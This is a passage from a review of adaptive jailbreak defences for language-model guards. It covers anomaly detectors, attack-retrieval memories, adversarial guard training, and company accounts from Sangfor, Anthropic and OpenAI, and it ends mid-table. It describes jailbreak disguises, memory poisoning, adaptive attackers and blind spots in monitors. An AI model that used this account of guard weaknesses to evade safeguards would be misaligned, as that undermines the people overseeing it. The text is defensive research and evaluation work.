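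The experiment begins after someone has noticed a successful attack, so it leaves out the attacks that succeed before then. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer once it has gone out, perhaps through a review too slow or too expensive to run before every reply. If a company notices each success with probability q, an average of 1/q attacks will have succeeded by the time it notices one. At a probability of 1 in 100, that means about 100 successful jailbreaks to obtain the "one example". Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks to shorten this period.

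### Detecting the attack automatically

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the detection of new attacks. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had replaced a menu-based customer service bot, limited to answers its developers had written, with one that uses a language model and accepts any text. The company's engineers had found that existing guards recognised only the attacks in their training data.

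Yang and colleagues took 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and disguised each one in three ways. An unmodified Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters blocked 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those wrapped in a template, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in an encoded form. With 100 prompts in each group, any of these rates could be off by about 10 points, but the drops are larger than that. The underlying requests were the same in every group, so the drops came from the disguises and not from harms missing from the guard's categories.

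AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters. Beside its verdict of safe or unsafe, it measures how unusual each prompt is. The system turns a prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), and compares it with the average list for safe training prompts and the average for unsafe ones:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

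Here μ is the average for class c, safe or unsafe, and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread around their averages. This is the Mahalanobis distance. If each prompt were represented by a single number instead of a list, it would be the number of standard deviations from the average. If a prompt lies far from both averages, the system treats it as out-of-distribution and updates the guard. In the best-performing version, "far" meant further than 99% of the training prompts.

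The update uses LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each step uses one prompt and takes 0.6 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the same update to the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 prompts made with ten attack methods and on 954 ordinary prompts. It found 95.5% of the attacks, with a precision of 96.8%. They then held back 50 prompts per method for testing and updated AdaptiveGuard on the rest. It reached its best performance after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed four. An operator could therefore use the same procedure to make a static open-weight guard reactive. However, AdaptiveGuard needed as many as 38 updates for one method, and both guards learned slowly from encoded prompts and from translations into a language with little training data.

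They also trained one guard on all ten attack methods in sequence, as a company would. It blocked 100% of the test prompts when it trained on every available example, and 98% on average when training stopped early. They tested each method on its own test set as the guard learned it, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the guard forgot earlier methods as it learned later ones.

The detector's precision would be much lower in a live service. The published figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If ten out of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the detector would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 350 ordinary prompts. A system that then trained on every flagged prompt as an attack would mostly learn to block harmless text. The experiment doesn't test this, because Yang and colleagues updated and tested the guard only on prompts from the 992 attacks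 that the detector had correctly identified, leaving out its false alarms and the attacks it missed.

Prompt length may also have made detection easier. The guard was trained on prompts of under 100 characters to match Transurban's traffic, and many jailbreaks are far longer. It could therefore do well partly by flagging long prompts, which would help less in a service whose users often paste in documents. Ming and colleagues raise the opposite problem, harmful content that resembles ordinary traffic.

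### Storing attacks instead of retraining

Defences that retrieve stored attacks need no retraining, and Peng and colleagues included a version of this approach among their five defences. A month earlier, in October 2024, *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) used a database of jailbreak templates to help a model separate a harmful question from the text disguising it.

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) place retrieved examples in the main model's prompt instead of using a separate guard. Each example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer. The store starts with 50,000 plain requests, and the operator adds examples of each new attack as it appears.

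The experiment added 100 examples for each of three attacks, including two from RapidResponseBench. The table gives the average attack success across three models. The middle column gives results for a defence that shows the model the same few examples every time.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
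| Persuading the model to relax its rules | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hiding the request in another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval beat the fixed examples each time, but a fifth of the rule-relaxing attacks still succeeded. Once the store held 8 to 16 examples of this attack, the system retrieved the right kind almost every time, even from among 50,000 others. So most of the remaining failures must have come from models that were given relevant examples and answered anyway.

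Chen and colleagues argue that retrieval scales better than rapid response because repeatedly fine-tuning a language model takes substantial resources, may cause forgetting, and has to be done again for every model a company has adapted to a different task. That is a fair objection to retraining the main model, but Peng and colleagues' best defence retrained only the guard, and one guard can protect many main models. Retrieving four examples per prompt also increased the time to complete a general knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the search model needed another 29 gigabytes of memory.

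### Memory compared with fine-tuning

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) provides the closest comparison between storing attacks and retraining on them. Its guard has a memory of general attack descriptions, each specifying when to block a certain kind of request and when to allow a harmless one that looks similar. For example, an entry about persuasion might block requests that pose as research but seek operational detail about weapons, while allowing a discussion of safety protocols that uses the same vocabulary. A language model writes the entries, and another call to a language model discards retrieved entries that don't apply.

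Their results partly answer Ming and colleagues' complaint that stored attacks help little against variants. With no memory, the guard missed 52.8% of harmful prompts, averaged over six kinds of attack and a set of undisguised requests. Storing past prompts unchanged lowered the miss rate only to 42.4%, which supports the complaint. Storing general descriptions of the attacks lowered it to 15.5%, but the guard then refused 13.7% of harmless prompts. When each entry also drew on a matching harmless request and described what to allow as well as what to block, the guard missed 13.2% of harmful prompts and refused 3.7% of harmless ones.

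To simulate a new attack, Choi and colleagues withheld one of the six kinds of attack, built the memory from the other five and then sent the withheld kind as a stream of prompts. The guard had to decide on each prompt before learning from it. They repeated this for all six kinds on each of two benchmarks, one of harmful questions to a chatbot and one of harmful tasks for an AI agent that uses tools. Learning during the stream improved the balance between missed attacks and false refusals in 11 of the 12 cases and made almost no difference in the other.

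Averaged over the six attacks on agents, the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from about 44% to 20%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from about 6% to 14%. The results were better for chatbots, as the first two rows of the next table show. The third row is for Qwen3-8B, the model behind the guard, fine-tuned on the same interactions that were stored in the memory. All three guards were tested on attacks that had not been used to prepare them.

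| Guard for a chatbot | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no further learning | 23.5% | 3.4% | 84.8 |
| Memory, learning during the stream | 12.7% | 4.5% | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no further learning | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |

The combined score gives equal weight to blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. Choi and colleagues call it F1, but it doesn't use precision, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores of most other guards.

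The learning memory did best by this score, but it was the only one of the three guards that learned from the new attack. When neither the memory nor the fine-tuned guard could learn during the stream, the fine-tuned guard scored higher. The choice also depends on the harm. The fine-tuned guard missed fewer than 1 attack in 100, while the learning memory missed about 1 in 8, but the fine-tuned guard also refused nearly a fifth of harmless requests. An operator worried about weapons instructions might accept that many false refusals, at least on that subject, but they would annoy the users of a general chatbot.

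Choi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the guard stricter in general without teaching it to recognise the new attack, because its score hardly changed from one attack to another. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning increased refusals less than any other defence. Much of the difference is probably due to the harmless prompts, which were ordinary chatbot questions in Peng and colleagues' tests but were written to resemble the attacks in Choi and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues also trained on many more examples and reset the threshold afterwards to keep refusals down. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning on attacks adds few refusals of everyday requests but makes a guard more likely to block anything that looks like a jailbreak.

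Choi and colleagues' experiment assumes less about detection than the earlier ones. A separate language model judged whether the guard had made a mistake in each exchange, without seeing the correct labels. For the chatbot, replacing this reviewer's judgements with the correct labels changed the final score by at most 1.6 points for any attack, so automatic review may be good enough to base the updates on. But half of the prompts in the stream were harmful, and the researchers had prepared a harmless counterpart for each. In a live service, the reviewer would have to find a few attacks among many ordinary prompts, and the system would have to write the harmless counterparts itself.

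An attacker can also try to corrupt the memory. In tests by Choi and colleagues, this increased refusals of harmless prompts more than it increased successful attacks. They first built the memory from clean data, then had a simulated attacker feed misleading interactions into the learning process at a rate of 20%. When the false entries labelled harmful requests as safe, the share of attacks getting through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. When they labelled safe requests as harmful, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised those refusals to 32.1%.

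Speed may limit where such a guard is practical. The full system took about 13 seconds per prompt on one graphics card. Leaving out the check for irrelevant entries reduced this to 2.3 seconds but made the guard slightly less accurate. AdaptiveGuard's much smaller classifier took about 0.01 seconds in its own tests.

### Training against an attacker that responds

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the test attacks without reference to the updated guard. None of them examined the updated guard to find attacks it still missed. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works might design attacks around it. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who know both the guard's instructions and the contents of its memory.

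Researchers often reuse attacks, which makes this gap harder to see. Peng and colleagues' benchmark, Chen and colleagues' tests and Choi and colleagues' comparison all include the technique of hiding a request in another task. Ming and colleagues observe that most research on new jailbreaks presents a method of attack, but little of it includes a test set for others to use. Even when an experiment withholds an attack from the guard, the attack may have been public for years, so the guard's underlying language model may have been trained on descriptions of it.

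*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) trained a guard against a simulated attacker that responds to it. The attacker collects a pool of strategies from public sources and expands it by combining and altering them. A new strategy joins the pool only if it works often enough against a test model. When an attempt fails, the attacker uses the result to choose what to try next. The guard starts from Qwen3Guard and trains in rounds, each time on attacks aimed at its current version.

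This is anticipatory training, although some strategies come from public sources, where other people may already have used them.

In each round, the attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It makes a limited number of attempts to get the guard to misjudge each prompt and passes on the first that works, or the last one if none does. The guard then learns to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(G_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

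where x is the plain prompt, x̃ its disguised version, y the correct label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The symbol θ stands for the guard's weights, and 𝔼 for an average over the prompts. The second term keeps up the guard's performance on plain prompts, and Qi and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight by setting λ to 1.

Training on disguised harmless prompts kept the guard from blocking many more harmless requests. The finished guard let through 80% of a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. That fell to 59% when Qi and colleagues trained it without disguising the harmless prompts, and to 25% when they removed harmless prompts from the training altogether. Recall rose in both cases, but a guard can always raise its recall by blocking more of everything. Choi and colleagues' paired memory entries had a similar effect, which suggests that harmless look-alikes are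 as important as attacks when a guard learns from disguised prompts.

The finished guard averaged 95.0% recall on nine benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the next best guard tested. To find out where the gain came from, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, without this training | 84.7% |
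| One fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool of strategies, no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Growing pool of strategies, with feedback from the guard | 95.0% |

Training once on a fixed set of attacks, which any developer could do before release, produced nearly half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard. Letting the pool of strategies grow did not help by itself, as the version without feedback scored slightly below the one with a fixed pool of 200. The further gain appeared only when the attacker's choices also depended on what the current guard had missed. Some differences are only a point or two, so repeating the training could change the order of the middle rows.

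The nine benchmarks are fixed collections, so they don't measure how well a guard holds up when the attacker keeps adapting. To test this, Qi and colleagues ran guards from several stages of training against families of attack excluded from training. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage and 26% of the time against the guard from the 200-strategy stage. The rate fell only to 49% when the attacker's pool was kept at 50 strategies. Training against a changing attacker therefore also helped against unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of these still got past the best guard.

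They also tested attackers and guards from different stages against each other, which roughly simulates a static guard facing people who keep looking for ways past it. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard that had trained against only 50. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better. Both sides came from the same team and set of methods, so the exact rates may not carry over to human attackers, who can use ideas that the simulated attacker would never generate.

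## Case reports: guards updated in live services

In the experiments, researchers supplied the attacks to each guard, but a company has to find them among ordinary traffic, confirm that they are real and release a repaired guard without blocking its customers' normal work. Sangfor and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of how they do this. These self-reported accounts differ in what they cover. Sangfor gives the most detail about updating, while Anthropic gives the most about computing costs and refusals.

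### One threat through Sangfor's loop

Sangfor deployed a new version of its guard on March 30, 2026. It had trained the guard on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English, most of which its security staff wrote to customers' requirements. Until then, the staff had handled three or four new threats a month by hand. From April, SESG, a system of three AI agents, took over most of this work. Ming and colleagues follow the guard through six updates. The fourth, which targeted requests for help with gambling, illustrates the process.

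The first sign of a gap like this is usually a customer's complaint. A bank, for example, may notice that the guard let through requests for betting advice. These are plain questions, with no sign of an attack, on a subject that the guard's training did not cover.

SESG also has a detector for subjects that nobody has reported. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar items in the training data, N(x). The novelty score is the average distance from those ten:

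$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\right)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for texts with the same meaning, so a conversation with a similarity of 0.9 to all ten neighbours scores 0.1. SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores, groups similar ones together and alerts staff once a group has 30 members. Staff then decide whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. The minimum of 30 spares them many false alarms, but the detector may never alert them to a rare harm. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats it found.

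Once staff confirm a threat, they describe it and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, the description separates text that advances gambling, such as advice on stakes or cheating, from text that only discusses it, such as a regulator's analysis or a warning. This takes about two hours and is the only human work in a normal round. Ming and colleagues keep the human check because it makes the training data harder to poison.

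Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, then take about five hours to write about 4,000 training items. Half are harmful and half harmless, with equal numbers in Chinese and English. For a new subject, such as gambling, all the harmless items are about that subject and resemble harmful ones, so the guard can't succeed by blocking every mention of it. For a new jailbreak technique, the models identify how the technique changes a text and apply the same changes to plain requests from a stock of more than 100,000.

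A second agent checks the batch in about three hours. It judges each label against the boundary that staff wrote and sends faulty items back for repair. It then runs the current guard eight times on every remaining item. Every item that the guard gets wrong at least once or answers with low confidence goes into the training set, along with a sample of the easier ones. For gambling, this left 2,740 of the 4,000 items.

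The third agent retrains the guard, which takes about six hours on eight GPUs. Each time, it starts from the original Qwen3-1.7B and trains it on the data kept from every round so far. The new version goes into service if it passes a test on both new and old threats. If it fails, it gets a corrective stage of reinforcement learning or a fresh batch of data, and after two failures the threat is referred to staff.

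The gambling test set has 357 harmful and 399 harmless items. The published rates imply that the March guard missed 205 harmful items and flagged 71 harmless ones, while the updated guard missed 4 and flagged 6.

### Fifteen threats in two months

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG resolved 14 of them without handing them over to staff. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that generate its training data are weak in such languages. The method therefore helps least in languages that guards already tend to cover poorly.

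A round of adaptation with SESG took about 16 hours, or 24 if it needed the corrective stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues say that SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time, but their figures give a range from about a fifth to three-fifths. These times exclude the review before release, which Ming and colleagues now count among the main limits on the pace of updates.

The next table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. The second column, calculated from the test set sizes, shows the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything. The static column gives the best result for each threat among eight open-weight guards with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters.

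| Threat | Flag everything | March guard | After its update | Best static open guard | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 69.8 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 69.4 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 82.1 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 64.2 | 52.4 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 79.7 | 84.1 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
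| Requests in mathematical notation | 62.4 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

Some of the higher scores overstate performance. The March guard scored 84.1 on role-play by flagging nearly all the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones. Sangfor's update fixed the overblocking in this case, cutting the false positive rate from 67% to about 2% while leaving recall almost unchanged.

AdaptiveGuard's detector never fired on the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, which look like ordinary sentences, so the system never updated itself for them. This is direct evidence for Ming and colleagues' objection that anomaly detectors overlook harm in ordinary prose. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the training batch, but Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch. Its scores on those threats are therefore probably better than it would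 have achieved alone.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The team behind these results includes Sangfor engineers, and the tests favour their product. Sangfor chose threats that its guard was letting through. It filled the test sets largely with harmful items the guard had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, which lowers the starting scores. This can't account for all of the improvement, since the March guard caught 43% of the harmful gambling items.

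The static guards had not been trained on these threats, while Sangfor's guard was trained on thousands of examples of each. The comparison shows that training on a threat helps a guard against it, and any guard's owner could do that training. Sangfor's staff reached similar scores by hand, but more slowly. When Ming and colleagues repeated the six updates on three other models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the final versions all scored above 95 on every threat. An operator with an open-weight model and the same data could probably do as well.

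Some of the gap reflects policy rather than robustness. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the country where the guard runs, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the national reputation. One item in the territorial set asks about hot pot in Chongqing on the false premise that the city belongs to South Korea. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on this set, but Meta did not design it to block such questions, and operators in other countries may be content to allow them. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored only between 14 and 27, although the model was developed in China. Missing dangerous advice about a gas leak is more clearly a failure, whichever country the guard runs in.

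Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on prompts they made or collected from three published attacks, which depend less on Sangfor's traffic. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. The final F1 scores of 92 to 97 correspond to recall of about 86% to 94%, up from 56% to 70% in March.

The static Qwen3Guard-8B scored within a point of the updated guard on two of these attacks, both of which were public before Qwen3Guard came out. On the third, published in 2026, it scored 61 and the updated guard scored 94. These results are consistent with static guards falling behind as new attacks appear, but the evidence is thin. The third attack uses classical Chinese, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93 on the classical Chinese prompts from Sangfor's own traffic.

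### Anthropic's classifiers

Many of the threats Sangfor guards against are tolerable in small numbers, but Anthropic designed its best-known guards to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where one successful attempt could be too many. Anthropic also does more of the work on its guards before release than Sangfor does. In May 2025, it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections for models that might significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain such weapons. The company described its approach as making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that succeed and improving the defences in response.

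The main protection is a type of guard introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is harmful and what is acceptable in a subject. Developers use these rules to generate synthetic prompts and answers of both kinds, then train the guard on them. This training is anticipatory because it doesn't require an observed attack.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports two large tests of early versions of its guard. In the first, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a subject. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the guard on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

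Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version of the guard added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of production traffic. It also checked prompts and answers separately, and testers learned to make each look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a guard that checks the answer together with the prompt while the main model is still writing.

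That guard cost half as much again to run, so they put a cheap first stage in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway while producing an answer. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the logits from the two stages:

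$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}$$

Combining them helps because the probe and the separate guard tend to make different mistakes. The next table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
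|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers judged separately | 100% | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150% | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 23% to the computing needed, the newest would add less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, the roughly 198,000 attempts against the newest design would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards, questions and protected models also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

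In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the newest design on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The guard ran alongside the live service and would have refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%). That figure includes correct refusals, so the rate of mistaken ones must be lower. The overall rate was well below the first published version's 0.38% but slightly above the rates for the two intermediate designs.

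### Bounties and rapid response

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed. To find them, it runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Someone who needs 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the top reward.

Anthropic also plans to use the bounty to test its monitoring. It will run its monitors on the systems that bounty hunters attack and measure how well the monitors identify people who get past the guard. This would provide an estimate of the probability of noticing a successful attack, which Peng and colleagues could not estimate in their experiment. Anthropic's public report does not include a figure for this probability.

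Anthropic can repair the guard with Peng and colleagues' method of training on generated variations. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the first half cut attack success on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The training also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Splitting the data by date makes the test more realistic, because the guard faced attacks that people submitted after the ones in its training data. But, as in most of the earlier experiments, nobody attacked the retrained guard itself.

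Building the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Putting it into production could take days more, so retraining is evidently one of the faster steps. Anthropic generally estimates that adjusting its classifiers takes 1 to 10 days, though an attack that requires a new kind of defence could take weeks or months. Sangfor's 16 hours isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 10 days, because Sangfor's measurement ends before release review.

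In the same report, Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considers this tolerable because it assumes that someone trying to build a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so brief access would not be enough. The company concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little help, and the theory of reactive learning offers no guarantee against those threats either.

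### A bypass after launch

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, put these procedures under public pressure. Its guards cover cybersecurity as well as biology, and Anthropic set them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade at launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic probably adjusted the guard within days, though one question is weak evidence of that.

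The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, but the units differ because a session can contain many queries, and Fable 5's guards also cover more subjects. The figure includes justified interventions, so it is not a false positive rate.

SC Media reported that a bug bounty for Fable 5, with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, produced no universal jailbreaks and two task-specific ones. Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass for the safeguards, and the US Commerce Department applied export controls. *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a news summary by ThreatCluster, reports that the resulting suspension lasted 19 days. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier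 that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the bypass.

The 19 days include the government's decisions as well as the technical repair, so they are not a measure of adaptation time. The 99% applies to the reported bypass, and variants may be harder to block.

Anthropic responded with a proposed scale of jailbreak severity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Quartz (2026) describes four criteria that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works, how easily someone could use it for harm and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic presents its framework as a basis for discussion. An agreed scale would help operators decide which failures to repair at once and which to leave until the next scheduled update.

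By September, Anthropic had reduced the number of false positives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, although the guards still intervene more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepts blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak when it released the model.

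### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also follows a fast check with a more careful one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A classifier flags messages about sensitive areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For flagged messages, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the main model's activations. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes this classifier separately for each one. Even a classifier that nobody has defeated therefore needs retraining when the company changes its main model.

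Before release, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Much of the internal testing relied on access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's private safeguard policies, which customers don't have. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four outside firms, which could see where in the system a request had failed, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

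SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mistakenly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These results include refusals by the main model, so they don't isolate the effect of the guards.

After release, OpenAI may also impose stricter blocking, restricted access or a ban on accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors. This reduces exposure without changing the guard.

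OpenAI runs bounties too, though the one for GPT-5.5 was narrow. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Applicants needed relevant experience, and testing was limited to one product and ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026.

### What the companies keep private

OpenAI has a team and a procedure for repairing newly found weaknesses, but the Astra card doesn't include repair times. OpenAI also gives no production refusal rate or computing cost for the misuse monitors, so outsiders can't compare its service with Anthropic's on these points. OpenAI keeps its fuller safeguards report internal, and Anthropic published its 2025 report without the detailed threat models or the arrangements for services run by partners. Both companies explain that some details would help attackers.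 That is a fair reason to withhold a detection threshold, but a weaker reason to withhold the average repair time.

None of the three accounts gives the time between an attack's first success and its discovery. A 16-hour repair might follow a day of exposure or several months. The companies also do not publish the share of successful attacks that their monitors miss, which is hard to measure. Bounties and planted test attacks could provide an estimate, but hired testers may behave differently from people who want to avoid notice.

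Ming and colleagues released the nine test sets they used on Sangfor's product, so anyone can score an open-weight guard on the same threats. But people without access to the product can't confirm its scores or test it on their own attacks.

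## Side effects: what updating a guard can break

Retraining a guard on a new attack can change its verdicts on other inputs. It may miss attacks it used to catch or start refusing harmless requests. It may also learn from examples that someone mislabelled, by mistake or on purpose. The retrained guard only helps once the people running the old one switch to it.

### Forgetting

A guard's knowledge of old and new threats is stored in the same weights. Training on a new threat adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new examples, which can undo what earlier training achieved. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes two common remedies: updating only some of the weights, or limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Researchers often study these methods assuming that the old training data is no longer available.

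AdaptiveGuard uses the first remedy, since LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues scored the guard after each update on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 was 85% after the last update and had barely changed across updates. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, updated the same way, finished at 80%. AdaptiveGuard had an advantage, because its original training used other prompts from the same collection.

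When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights, it blocked every attack in the test sets, but its F1 on the ordinary prompts was 0.800, compared with 0.852 with LoRA. A guard that flagged all 954 prompts would score 0.803, so full fine-tuning probably produced a guard that labelled almost everything unsafe. The updates contained only attacks, so the training did not penalise flagging safe prompts. The guard may have lost only its ability to recognise safe text, although the problem looks like forgetting.

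Yang and colleagues also restarted from the original guard for each of the ten attack methods in this test. Their result covers a few dozen updates on one kind of attack, and is little evidence of how a guard would perform after a year of updates.

Sangfor still has its old data, so it can use a more direct remedy and retrain from the base model on everything it has kept. It releases a new version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and its F1 on every earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the previous version's. In the six updates that Ming and colleagues followed, the largest drop on an earlier threat was 0.8 points on the test sets from live traffic.

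The rule compares each version only with the one before, so the guard's score on a threat learned in the first round could fall by 25 points over the next five rounds and still comply. It also applies only to threats that Sangfor has already identified. After the second update, the guard's recall on a published attack that uses mathematical notation fell from about 64% to 55%. In the fifth round, the corrective stage of training improved the scores on all five threats learned so far but lowered F1 on Sangfor's own set of mathematical requests from 73.2 to 68.7. The guard did not train on that threat until the sixth round. Updates can also weaken general screening. F1 on a public moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell by 4 points in the fourth update, though most of the loss was temporary.

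*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a different design, in which developers train a separate expert model for each new threat and freeze the existing ones. They then update only the router, which assigns each input to an expert. Training on new threats can't degrade the frozen experts, but a retrained router could start sending familiar attacks to the wrong one. Developers would therefore need to retest the router on old threats, as they would any other guard.

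### Over-blocking

When a type of threat is unfamiliar, a guard tends to make mostly one kind of mistake, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. Sangfor's March guard caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests, but it wrongly blocked 66.87% of harmless role-play. This is probably because the gambling requests read like ordinary questions, while role-play of any kind resembled the jailbreaks in the guard's training data.

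When choosing training examples, Sangfor's system keeps every hard item, meaning one that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about. The published totals imply that about 1,520 of the hard gambling items were harmful and 560 were harmless. A guard trained on those alone could go from missing gambling requests to flagging too many. To prevent this, the system adds some easy items, at a higher rate for the label the guard already handles well.

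Ming and colleagues tested several mixtures. The next table gives the results for gambling, with the published rates converted into numbers of test items.

| New training data | Items | Harmful missed, of 357 | Harmless flagged, of 399 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (March guard) | 0 | 205 | 71 | 52.4 |
| Hard items only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 | 90.1 |
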